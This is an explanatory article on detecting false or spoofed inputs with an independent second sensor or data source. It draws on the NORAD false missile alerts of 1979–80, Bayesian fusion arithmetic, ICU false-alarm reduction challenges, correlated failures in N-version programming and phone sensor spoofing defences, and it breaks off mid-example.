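# Using an independent second sensor or data source to detect spoofed and mislabelled inputs

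## What a second channel is, and how one exposed false missile warnings

A system that detects or classifies things often relies on a single source of evidence, such as a camera, a radio receiver or a file of labelled examples. If that source is wrong, the system can't detect the error, because every later step starts from the same false input. The usual remedy is to add a second source that fails for different reasons. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the operator has reason to investigate. Engineers use this method to detect forged navigation signals, ships that broadcast another vessel's name, synthetic voices and wrongly labelled training data. One of its best-documented tests came earlier, in the network that monitors for nuclear attack on the United States.

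### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 and 1980, computers at the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, falsely reported Soviet missile attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained to the Senate how the network around those computers worked.

Satellites were supposed to detect a launch first, almost at once, from the infrared light of the burning rocket motor. Ground radars then tracked the missile as a solid object. The Pave Paws radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. The report calls this arrangement dual phenomenology, because the two detections depend on different physical phenomena. Each kind of sensor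 makes mistakes that the other is unlikely to share. Sunlight on cloud can resemble the glow of a motor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit produces a good radar echo, but it has no burning motor for the satellites to detect.

How the data was routed mattered as much as the physics of the sensors. Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data straight to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent the results on. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine-launched missile attack, one computed from data sent directly by the sensors and one prepared by NORAD.

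On 9 November 1979 NORAD's display showed a mass raid, and the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), an overview of declassified documents, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) repeated that account. How the data crossed remains unknown. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported after four months of work that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

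The direct feeds exposed the error quickly. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), written by a White House military aide, passed on the explanation that Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had written for President Carter. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches, though both were working normally. Brown wrote that the final verdict came less than six minutes after the first alarm; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. In that time ten fighters took off, as the National Security Archive recounts, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

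The alerts of June 1980 had a different origin. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending filler messages, which had the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. Hart and Goldwater trace the alerts to a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages, which began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. In mid-July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, so the diagnosis was not entirely certain.

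The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes the sequence of false warnings on 3 June. SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200. Six minutes after the first false display, it showed 2,020 more, labelled as coming from BMEWS. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles marked as already landed. NORAD's own screen showed nothing wrong because data reached it by another route. When SAC telephoned to ask about the attack, NORAD's staff knew of none, and they could not see what their own equipment was sending out.

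Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false, and Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another. Only the first reason would have worked equally well in both years. In November, the false data came from a program written to imitate an attack, so they presumably looked like one, and every command post saw the same data. Comparing copies of a message can catch errors introduced during transmission, but not errors already in the original.

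The comparison did not prevent the first reactions. Within two minutes of the false display on 3 June, SAC's crews had orders to start their engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had declared there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A software trap that NORAD had installed in the meantime failed to stop the bad messages.

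At that time SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater write that afterwards his orders, under most conditions, were to compare data directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. Budura's NORAD briefing paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), gives a stricter version of the new rule, in which SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived. *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum that a US appeals panel declassified in January 2025, confirms that the Joint Staff clarified the procedures on 12 June, but the lines that state them are still redacted. The command posts also gained a way to communicate that bypassed the computers. A fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, describes a permanently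 open secure telephone line over which one centre could overrule a false display at another.

### Why the separate path mattered

In November the false data entered at NORAD's computer, and in June they entered at the equipment after it. Both points are downstream of the satellites and radars, so dual phenomenology alone would not have caught the errors. If every satellite and radar had reported only through NORAD's outgoing messages, SAC would have seen 2,020 missiles no matter how many kinds of sensor had detected none. A separate path to the sensors' own data exposed the errors.

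BMEWS reported only to NORAD, so SAC had no direct BMEWS feed to consult when its screen showed a BMEWS warning of 2,020 missiles. Its officers had to check the warning against satellite data, which should have shown the missiles' motors burning several minutes earlier, or use the telephone.

In both years the evidence against an attack was that sensors had detected nothing, which is useful evidence only if they would have detected a real attack. Forden and colleagues describe a case where this condition held only in part. In January 1995 Russian radars tracked a scientific rocket from Norway whose flight closely resembled that of a submarine-launched US Trident missile. Russia's satellites were monitoring the missile fields in the continental United States and detected no launches, which ruled out an attack from there. The satellites could not reliably monitor the oceans, so the lack of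 detections was only weak evidence against a submarine launch, and Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before they ended the alert.

A second channel may be silent because its line is broken, or it may detect something unrelated just as a false warning arrives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the 1979 alert would have been far more serious if communications had been down or if the radars had picked up unrelated launches. On 15 March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them looked threatening enough for NORAD to call in senior officers. If the chip had failed that day, some of the sensors would have appeared to confirm the false warning.

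### Channels, errors and their causes

Here, a channel is a route by which evidence about the world reaches a system, such as a sensor, a data feed or a person who labels pictures. A second channel is one added to an existing detector to confirm or contradict it. Whether two routes count as two channels depends on the failure in question. SAC's direct satellite display and NORAD's processed version of the same satellite data were separate channels when the fault was in the chip, but a fault in the satellite would have made both wrong, so for that failure they were a single channel.

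A detector's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of real cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. The satellites' designers had to trade one against the other, since a detector sensitive enough to miss no launch will also react to other sources of heat. In 1979 NORAD convened 78 conferences over detections that might have threatened North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require the number of harmless events that the satellites observed and correctly did not flag. Forden and colleagues report that the American satellites are said to have detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War. If satellites rarely miss a launch, the absence of a detection is evidence that no launch took place, and calculating the strength of that evidence takes some probability theory.

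The warning network also provides examples of most ways an input can be wrong. One is an honest error, in which the sensor works as designed but real conditions produce a misleading signal. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar mistook a decaying rocket body for a submarine missile. Odom, who was on the conference call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the radar reported the launch with high confidence and predicted an impact off the coast of Oregon. The duty officer did not raise the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the same kind of error in 1983, when Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for the flames of a handful of missiles.

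A fault is a breakdown in the equipment, such as the chip failure of June 1980. The false reading it produces doesn't correspond to anything in the outside world, so a channel that does not pass through the broken part will usually not show the same reading.

A wrong label is harder to spot because the data may be valid. The attack scenario of November 1979 was valid test data that the system treated as live, and similar mix-ups continued after NORAD added safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two in March 1980. On 5 March, a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one during a test. On 6 March, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and transmitted test data as real. Staff recognised both errors immediately, largely because everyone involved knew that a test was under way. NORAD eventually removed the source of these mix-ups, which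 comparing channels cannot do, by moving its testing to a separate site. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, put the cost of the move at $16 million.

The fourth cause is forgery, which none of these alerts involved. A forger deliberately makes a false signal so that a receiver takes it for a real one. A faulty chip doesn't alter what the satellites show, but a forger who knows about the second channel may try to falsify that as well, so two channels that would never fail together by accident can be made to do so.

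### Fusing and comparing

Two channels can serve two conflicting purposes. One is fusion, which combines the evidence from both into a single estimate better than either could give. Forden and colleagues note that when two American warning satellites see the same launch, analysts can work out the missile's path more accurately than from one satellite alone. The other purpose is a consistency check, which compares the channels to see whether they agree as closely as they should if both are sound. Fusion assumes that both channels are roughly accurate, and the consistency check tests that assumption. If one display shows 200 missiles and the other shows none, the size of the gap is useful but the average of 100 is worthless.

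How much of that gap remains depends on when the system combines its channels. Early fusion merges the raw data, or features extracted from them, before any decision is made. Late fusion makes a separate decision from each channel and then combines those decisions.

A fire alarm with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, each reading from 0 to 100, could use either late or early fusion. In late fusion, each sensor votes for fire at 60 or above. In early fusion, the alarm adds the two readings and sounds at 90. If a smouldering fire reads 50 on both sensors, late fusion gets no votes and misses it, while early fusion combines the two weak signals into a total of 100 and sounds the alarm. If the smoke sensor jams at 100 in a cool, empty room where the heat sensor reads 5, early fusion sounds the alarm at 105, and nothing in the total shows that a sensor has broken. Late fusion produces one vote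 for fire and one against, so the caretaker can see that the sensors disagree, though not which one is at fault.

A designer can get some of the benefits of both early and late fusion by fusing early and also keeping the separate readings for a check. The officers at SAC in 1980 had two finished displays side by side, which is close to late fusion. If a computer had blended the direct feed with NORAD's messages before anyone saw either, the officers would have seen a single missile count, with nothing on the screen to compare it with.

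## How two verdicts are combined, and what this does to false alarms

Two detectors that agree give stronger evidence than either one alone. How much stronger depends on how often each detector is wrong and on how rare the event is.

### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose detector A flags 95% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. Its alarm is then 19 times as likely when the case is real as when it is harmless, so the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19. A reading with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence because it is equally likely in both cases, and a reading with a ratio below 1 is evidence that the case is harmless.

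By Bayes' theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is real by the alarm's likelihood ratio. These odds are the probability that the case is real divided by the probability that it is harmless. If one case in 1,000 is real, the odds before any alarm (the prior odds) are 1 to 999. An alarm from A multiplies them by 19, giving 19 to 999, so A's alarm is right only about 1.9% of the time.

Detector B flags 90% of real cases and 2% of harmless ones, which gives its alarm a ratio of 45. The effect of both alarms together depends on how often they coincide. Here the usual assumption is conditional independence: once the true state is known, one detector's error says nothing about the other's. Both detectors then sound in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of real cases and in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of harmless ones. The first figure is 855 times the second, and 855 is 19 × 45. In general:

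posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B

When both alarms sound, the odds are 855 to 999, a probability of about 46%. If the same harmless things tended to trigger both detectors, B's alarm would raise the probability less.

Counting the outcomes in a million cases, of which 1,000 are real, shows where the gain comes from and what it costs.

| Verdicts | Real cases | Harmless cases | Share that are real |
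|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 855 | 999 | 46% |
| Only A sounds | 95 | 48,951 | 0.19% |
| Only B sounds | 45 | 18,981 | 0.24% |
| Neither sounds | 5 | 930,069 | 0.0005% |

Used alone, A produces 49,950 false alarms and misses 50 real cases (5%). Raising an alarm only when both A and B flag a case cuts false alarms to 999 but increases misses to 145 (14.5%). Slightly more than half of the remaining alarms are still false, because harmless cases far outnumber real ones.

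A sensor's silence also has a likelihood ratio. If a warning satellite misses one launch in 100 and seldom reports a false one, its silence divides the odds of a launch by roughly 100. The ratio is much closer to 1 for a suspected submarine launch in waters that the satellite covers poorly, as in the Norwegian rocket alert of 1995.

### Both, either, or a weighted vote

The simplest ways to combine two verdicts are to raise an alarm only if both detectors do, or to raise one if either does. In the example, the "either" rule misses 5 of every 1,000 real cases, but it produces 68,931 false alarms, more than A or B would alone, and only 1.4% of its alarms are correct. Compared with a single detector, each rule lowers one error rate but raises the other.

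The choice between the "both" and "either" rules depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. When only A sounds, there are about 515 harmless cases for each real one, so responding makes sense only if a miss is more than 515 times as bad as a false alarm. When only B sounds, the figure is 422, and when both sound it is 1.2. The "both" rule is therefore best when a miss is between 1.2 and 422 times as bad as a false alarm, and the "either" rule is best above 515. Between 422 and 515, following B alone is best.

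Adding a third detector can reduce both missed cases and false alarms compared with a single detector. If three independent detectors each catch 90% of real cases and flag 5% of harmless ones, an alarm that requires at least two of them catches 97.2% and flags only 0.7%. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives the general rule, in which the alarm sounds if at least k of n sensors flag the input. With two sensors, "both" is k = 2 and "either" is k = 1.

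Counting votes treats all detectors as equally reliable. The Chair-Varshney rule weights each vote by the detector's error rates. A vote for an alarm adds the logarithm of the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. A vote against adds the logarithm of the ratio of the miss rate to the share of harmless cases in which the detector correctly raises no alarm, which is negative for any useful detector. The alarm sounds if the total exceeds a threshold set by the prior odds and how harmful each kind of error is. This is the multiplication rule again, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios.

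In natural logarithms, an alarm from A adds 2.94 to the combined score, and no alarm subtracts 2.94. An alarm from B adds 3.81, and no alarm subtracts 2.28. B's alarms have more weight than A's because B raises fewer false alarms, but the absence of an alarm from B has less weight because B misses twice as many real cases. A single reliability score for each detector would not capture this difference.

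Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2017), in *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks*, note that the rule becomes a simple majority vote when every sensor has the same error rate and is equally likely to err in either direction. Every vote then has the same weight, so only the difference between the votes for and against matters. A majority vote also requires a threshold of zero, which is correct when both states are equally likely and both errors are equally serious. The threshold is higher for a rare event. Suppose five detectors are each right 95% of the time, the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and both errors are equally serious. The alarm then needs four votes rather than three.

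The Chair-Varshney rule depends on conditional independence to be optimal, and Kallas points out that it also requires the error rates of every sensor, the prior probabilities and the weight given to each kind of error. A designer who lacks the last two can use the Neyman-Pearson rule, which maximises detection while keeping false alarms within the highest tolerable rate. Sensors can also send likelihood ratios instead of yes or no verdicts, which gives a strong alarm more weight than a marginal one but takes more bandwidth. All of these methods assume that each sensor reports its actual result.

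### Checking a heart alarm against the blood

Intensive care wards have enough false alarms to test these rules on unintentional errors. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an observational study that logged 2,942 alarms in 298 monitored hours. Of these, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and only 8% mattered. Clifford, Kella and colleagues (2016) warn in *False alarm reduction in critical care* that so many false alarms slow the staff's response and that the noise contributes to delirium in patients.

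Alarms for dangerous heart rhythms come mainly from the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the skin. A loose electrode, a restless patient or interference from surgical equipment can produce a trace that looks like a dangerous rhythm. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) explains that a second measurement helps because an electrical artefact comes with no matching change in blood flow. Many patients already wear a sensor that detects each pulse optically, and some have a catheter that measures pressure inside an artery. If the ECG appears to show that the heart has stopped while the arterial pressure rises and falls normally, the ECG is almost certainly wrong.

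An early study by Aboukhalil and colleagues checked the monitors' existing alarms against arterial pressure alone. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019) reports that this check removed 59.7% of the false alarms. It also silenced 9.4% of the genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, but no other genuine alarms. The check works like the "both" rule, since an alarm sounds only if the monitor raises it and the pressure does not contradict it. Such a check cannot find an event that the monitor missed, and each genuine alarm it silences lowers the detection rate.

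### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

In 2015 PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, and the Computing in Cardiology conference ran a competition on this problem. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the 1,250 recordings used, which came from four hospitals in the United States and Europe and were made on monitors from three large manufacturers. Each recording covers the five minutes before an alarm and contains two ECG signals plus a pulse signal, a pressure signal or both. Competitors received 750 recordings to develop their programs, and the organisers kept the other 500 for testing. No patient appeared in both sets.

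The alarms were of five types:

- asystole: no heartbeat for at least four seconds
- extreme bradycardia: a rate below 40 beats a minute for five beats in a row
- extreme tachycardia: a rate above 140 for 17 beats in a row
- ventricular tachycardia: five or more ventricular beats in a row at over 100 a minute
- ventricular flutter or fibrillation: a quivering waveform for at least four seconds

At least two experts reviewed each alarm independently, and the organisers used only alarms on which a two-thirds majority agreed. The verdicts "true" and "false" are therefore expert opinion, and the hardest cases are probably missing from the data.

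Each program had to let genuine alarms through and suppress false ones. Its score was the percentage of its decisions that were correct, except that each suppressed genuine alarm counted as five wrong decisions. The test set held 157 genuine alarms and 343 false ones. A program that let everything through would have scored 31.4, and one that suppressed everything would have scored 30.4, so competitors could gain little by heavily favouring either decision.

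The organisers supplied a basic cross-check as a starting point. It tested whether the pressure signal was clean enough to use, used the pulse signal if there was no pressure signal, and suppressed the alarm if the heart rate it calculated did not fit the alarm. According to Clifford, Kella and colleagues, this program suppressed 38% of the false alarms but also 14% of the genuine ones, for a score of 45.07. A physically separate measurement was not enough by itself, because the pulse and pressure channels have faults of their own, such as movement, disconnected sensors and clots in the catheter. A program has to detect these faults before it can use either channel to overrule another.

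The 38 competing teams submitted 215 open-source entries. The winning real-time program, by Plesinger, Klimes, Halamek and Jurak, checked each signal for stretches spoiled by artefacts and accepted a channel's evidence of a regular heartbeat only if that channel had none. It scored 81.39, silencing 88% of the false alarms but also 8% of the genuine ones, which were for rhythms that could kill the patient. The filtering raised the share of test alarms that were genuine from 31% to about 78%. About 4% of the silenced alarms were genuine.

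In the competition's second event, programs could also use data from the 30 seconds after the alarm, and this helped. The winning program, by Fallet, Yazdani and Vesin, suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of genuine ones, and scored 85.04. Monitoring standards require an alarm within 10 seconds of the medical event, so a hospital could not adopt this method unless the standards changed. Clifford, Kella and colleagues suggest reconsidering them.

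The results varied widely by type of alarm. In follow-up work published in 2016, the best score was 97.4 for asystole but 76.7 for ventricular tachycardia. One reason is that when ventricular tachycardia is relatively slow, the pulse and pressure can look almost normal, so the second channel contradicts a genuine alarm. The program with the best ventricular tachycardia score, by Kalidas and Tamil, did not use the pulse or pressure for that alarm. Some other scores are based on very few cases. The best score for extreme tachycardia was a perfect 100, but the test set contained only five false alarms of that type.

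The organisers also combined the programs by majority vote, with ties counted as genuine alarms. A vote among all 38 final entries scored only 60.15, because the many weak programs counted as much as the strong ones. A vote among the 13 best, ranked by their results on the training data, scored 84.26 and beat every individual entry. Independent errors would have allowed a much larger gain. If 13 programs made independent errors and each misjudged a quarter of the false alarms, their majority vote would misjudge only about 2%. Each of the top nine entrants misjudged less than a quarter, yet the vote among the 13 best misjudged 10%. This suggests that programs analysing the same recordings often misjudged the same ones.

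### Where later work stands

Au-Yeung and colleagues later tested a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, on the hidden test set. It used measures of signal quality and features of the heart rhythm. Their first version scored 79.89 and did badly on extreme bradycardia. They noticed that each extreme bradycardia recording had at least one reliable signal, so they changed the program to use the most reliable one. It then scored 83.08 in real time and 87.60 with the extra 30 seconds. Because they made the change after seeing their test results, the two later scores are probably slightly too high.

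*A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports scores between 52 and 59 for three standard neural network designs. The researchers' own network scored 60.35 from the signals alone. When they added the verdict of the 2015 winner's rules as an input, it scored 78.90, still below what the rules scored alone. It reached 84.47 only when they also trained it to compare the seconds before the alarm with an earlier stretch of the same patient's recording. Clinicians similarly judge a suspicious rhythm against what is normal for that patient.

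| Method (real-time test) | Genuine alarms kept | False alarms caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every alarm through | 100% | 0% | 31.4 |
| Organisers' basic cross-check | 86% | 38% | 45.07 |
| Winning entry, 2015 | 92% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Vote of the 13 best entries | 94% | 90% | 84.26 |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues | 95% | 85% | 83.08 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 96% | 86% | 84.47 |

After seven years of work, the best single program matched a simple vote among the original competitors. A shortage of labelled examples was part of the difficulty, and researchers have since moved to a larger collection called VTaC. It contains 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, all for ventricular tachycardia, the type that had proved hardest.

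The order reversed on VTaC, where the 2015 winner's rules scored 67.32 and a standard neural network scored 80.83 (Wu, Deep and colleagues, 2026, *SL-S4Wave*). The paper's own network, which first learned from unlabelled recordings, scored 83.25. The rules kept 94% of the genuine alarms but caught only 63% of the false ones.

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues reached a score of 85.08 by training their network to link the ECG to the blood pressure and pulse signals. The network learned to classify alarms and to reconstruct the patient's pressure and pulse signals from the same internal features. It reconstructed the pressure through a simple physical model of the arteries. An ECG artefact does not correspond to any plausible pressure wave, so features that encoded artefacts as heartbeats made the reconstruction worse, and training discouraged them. The same network scored 81.71 without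 the reconstruction task and 84.16 with a reconstruction that used no physical model, so most of the gain came from linking the channels and the rest from the physical model.

They also measured how much the second channel helped by removing it. Removing the pulse signal lowered the score by 4.85 points, and removing the pressure signal lowered it by 1.33. The pressure signal probably mattered less because only about 36% of the recordings had one, against 91% for the pulse. Replacing a signal with random noise, while still marking it as present, lowered the score more, by 6.42 points for the pulse and 4.98 for the pressure. A program can work around a channel marked as missing more easily than one that is wrong. These figures come from a single run, but they fit the experience of 2015.

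All these programs must either sound or silence every alarm, even when the evidence is poor. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) adds a third option, which is to defer the alarm to a person. Its method sets a limit on the share of silenced alarms that may be genuine, then chooses a policy that should stay within that limit with 95% confidence. With a limit of 5%, the system silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones on the standard test set, or about two of its 137 genuine alarms. With a limit of 10%, it silenced 87.4% of the false alarms but also 8.8% of the genuine ones.

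The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but VTaC has more than two per recording on average. The results also depended on how the data was split. Over 15 runs with other splits and a longer stretch of signal, the same type of policy with the 5% limit silenced 57.3% of false alarms and 4.5% of genuine ones.

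## When two channels fail together, and how to tell which one is wrong

In the two-detector example, a joint alarm was right 46% of the time because A and B seldom raised the same false alarm. If whatever triggers A falsely also triggers B half the time, A still flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless cases, but B now also flags 24,975 of those. Both detectors still flag 855 of the 1,000 real cases, so a joint alarm is right in 855 of 25,830 cases, or about 3.3%.

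The multiplication rule still works, but B's likelihood ratio has to come from the cases that A has already flagged. Among those, B flags 90% of the real ones and 50% of the harmless ones, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead of 45. This much overlap would raise B's overall false alarm rate to at least 2.5%, slightly above the 2% in the original example. A smaller overlap that leaves B's error rates unchanged still causes most of the drop from 45.

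| Share of A's false alarms that B repeats | Harmless cases both flag | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 999 | 46% |
| 10% | 4,995 | 15% |
| 50% | 24,975 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 49,950 | 1.7% |

In the last row, an alarm from both channels is right slightly less often than an alarm from A alone, which was right 1.9% of the time, because B removes some real cases and no harmless ones. Shared misses also weaken the "either" rule. If B misses half of the 50 real cases that A misses, the rule misses 25 in 1,000 instead of 5. The separate error rates of A and B don't show any of this, so a designer has to run both on the same cases and count the errors they share.

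### Where shared errors come from

Channels fail together when they share a cause of failure. Two sensors on one power supply go wrong together when the voltage drops, and two feeds timestamped by one clock are late together. Devices that run the same software have the same bugs. Two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled images tend to make the same mistakes.

The environment can also cause errors in several sensors at once. In an example from Elmenreich (2008), ambient light disturbs an infrared distance sensor, and adding more sensors of the same type repeats the error. Sensors of different types avoid this, but engineers often prefer identical ones because they are easier to compare and maintain.

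Programs written by separate people may still fail from a common cause. In the 1970s, engineers proposed that several teams write the same program independently, so that a majority vote among the versions would hide a mistake in any one of them. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

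Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. They were not allowed to discuss the project. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the entrance test would not remove a shared mistake from every program. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

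Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that about 127 joint failures would have been expected if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors of reasoning. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for only one of the two angles that a straight line can produce. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think the specification was to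 blame.

Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented the shared failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that a NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs written by a stricter method and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It adds that two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, so counting only identical bugs underestimates how often programs fail together.

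The reply also reports that an average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on roughly 1. Voting therefore made failures about 18 times rarer, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected them to become several hundred times rarer.

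Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entrance test. On a million inputs, the programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Instead of the smallest circle that encloses three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in tools from several companies. Every agent had worked from the same specification, and the models had probably learned from much of the same text.

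Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. Voting removed the failures unique to one program but not those that several programs shared.

### Independence against an attacker

Statistical independence applies to accidental errors. Multiplying the two channels' false alarm rates is meaningless if one attacker causes both alarms, because the attacker falsifies the second channel exactly when the first is false.

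Two channels are independent against an attacker if falsifying one does not help the attacker falsify the other. They are not independent if they share a password, if a single transmitter reaches both receivers, or if both feeds pass through the same computer. Two image classifiers may not be independent either, since an altered picture that fools one often fools another.

Two sensors can have independent errors but be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, or the reverse. Two thermometers in the same sunny window both read too high every afternoon, so their errors are strongly related. But if each has its own password, a forger who has broken into one is no closer to controlling the other. In a phone, the random noise in the gyroscope, which measures rotation, has little to do with the noise in the accelerometer, which measures changes in speed. But both contain tiny moving parts that sound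 of the right frequency can shake, so an attacker can use the same type of equipment against both.

*Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2019) pairs the gyroscope with the magnetometer, the phone's compass. Sound disturbs the gyroscope but not the magnetometer, and a magnetic coil does the reverse. An attacker must therefore coordinate two kinds of equipment to falsify both.

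The study compared this pairing with a simpler defence, SDI-1, which examines one sensor by itself. A classifier learns what normal and attacked readings look like, using features such as the average, maximum and spread. It can detect an attack that fills the sensor with meaningless values, but not one that replays genuine readings from an earlier occasion, because those readings are themselves normal.

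SDI-2 instead tests whether the two sensors describe the same movement. When a phone turns, the Earth's magnetic field appears to turn the opposite way from the phone's point of view. If ω is the rotation that the gyroscope measures and B is the field that the magnetometer measures, then

rate of change of B = −ω × B

where × is the vector cross product. The program calculates both sides and averages the squared difference between them. It reports an attack if, within a short window of time, 80% of these averages exceed a threshold. A replayed gyroscope recording fails the test unless the phone happens to be repeating the recorded movement or the attacker also controls the magnetometer. The equation does leave one gap. A rotation around the direction of the field doesn't change B at all, so a forged rotation around that axis would produce no mismatch.

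The researchers recorded each phone at rest, in a pocket, on a walk, on a run and while someone shook it, then attacked it with loudspeakers and a magnetic coil. In live tests on two Android phones, the single-sensor test, SDI-1, was right 97.6% to 99.1% of the time, and SDI-2, which adds a second channel, was right 97.0% to 99.0% of the time. The second channel therefore did not improve accuracy against attacks that SDI-1 was trained to detect. It helps against new attacks and replays. When the researchers trained a version of SDI-1 on normal readings only, as a defender facing an unknown attack would have to, it scored 99.2% on one phone but only 72% and 75% on two others, for which they had less data.

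SDI-2 is affected by noise from two sensors instead of one, and phone magnetometers are slow and noisy. On recordings from an iPhone SE, its accuracy was 74.4%, while several versions of SDI-1 classified the same phone's gyroscope recordings without error. Even at 98% accuracy, a phone that ran the test every second would raise 72 false alarms an hour if normal and attacked readings were misclassified at the same rate.

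### Finding the false channel

When the two sides of the SDI-2 equation differ, the gyroscope, the magnetometer or both may be wrong. Both sensors may also be right and the equation may not apply, because it assumes a steady magnetic field. The field around a phone changes when the person carrying it walks past a steel beam or an electric motor. The disagreement alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

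When two channels disagree, you need other information to tell which one is wrong. The best heart alarm programs got it by testing each signal for artefacts before using it. A record of past errors also helps. If one thermometer is wrong 10% of the time and another, independently, 1% of the time, a disagreement is 11 times as likely to come from an error in the first alone as from an error in the second alone. This reasoning works for accidental errors, but an attacker who knows the record can choose to falsify the more trusted thermometer.

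Three channels can settle the question by majority if no more than one is wrong. Voting is harder with real measurements because two accurate thermometers rarely show exactly the same number. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, solved this by treating each reading as a range, which always contains the true value if the sensor is accurate. The designer chooses f, the largest number of sensors that might be wrong at once. With n sensors, the true value must then lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method reports everything between the lowest and highest values that at least n − f ranges contain.

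Suppose four thermometers give these ranges in degrees, and at most one is wrong:

- thermometer 1: 18 to 21
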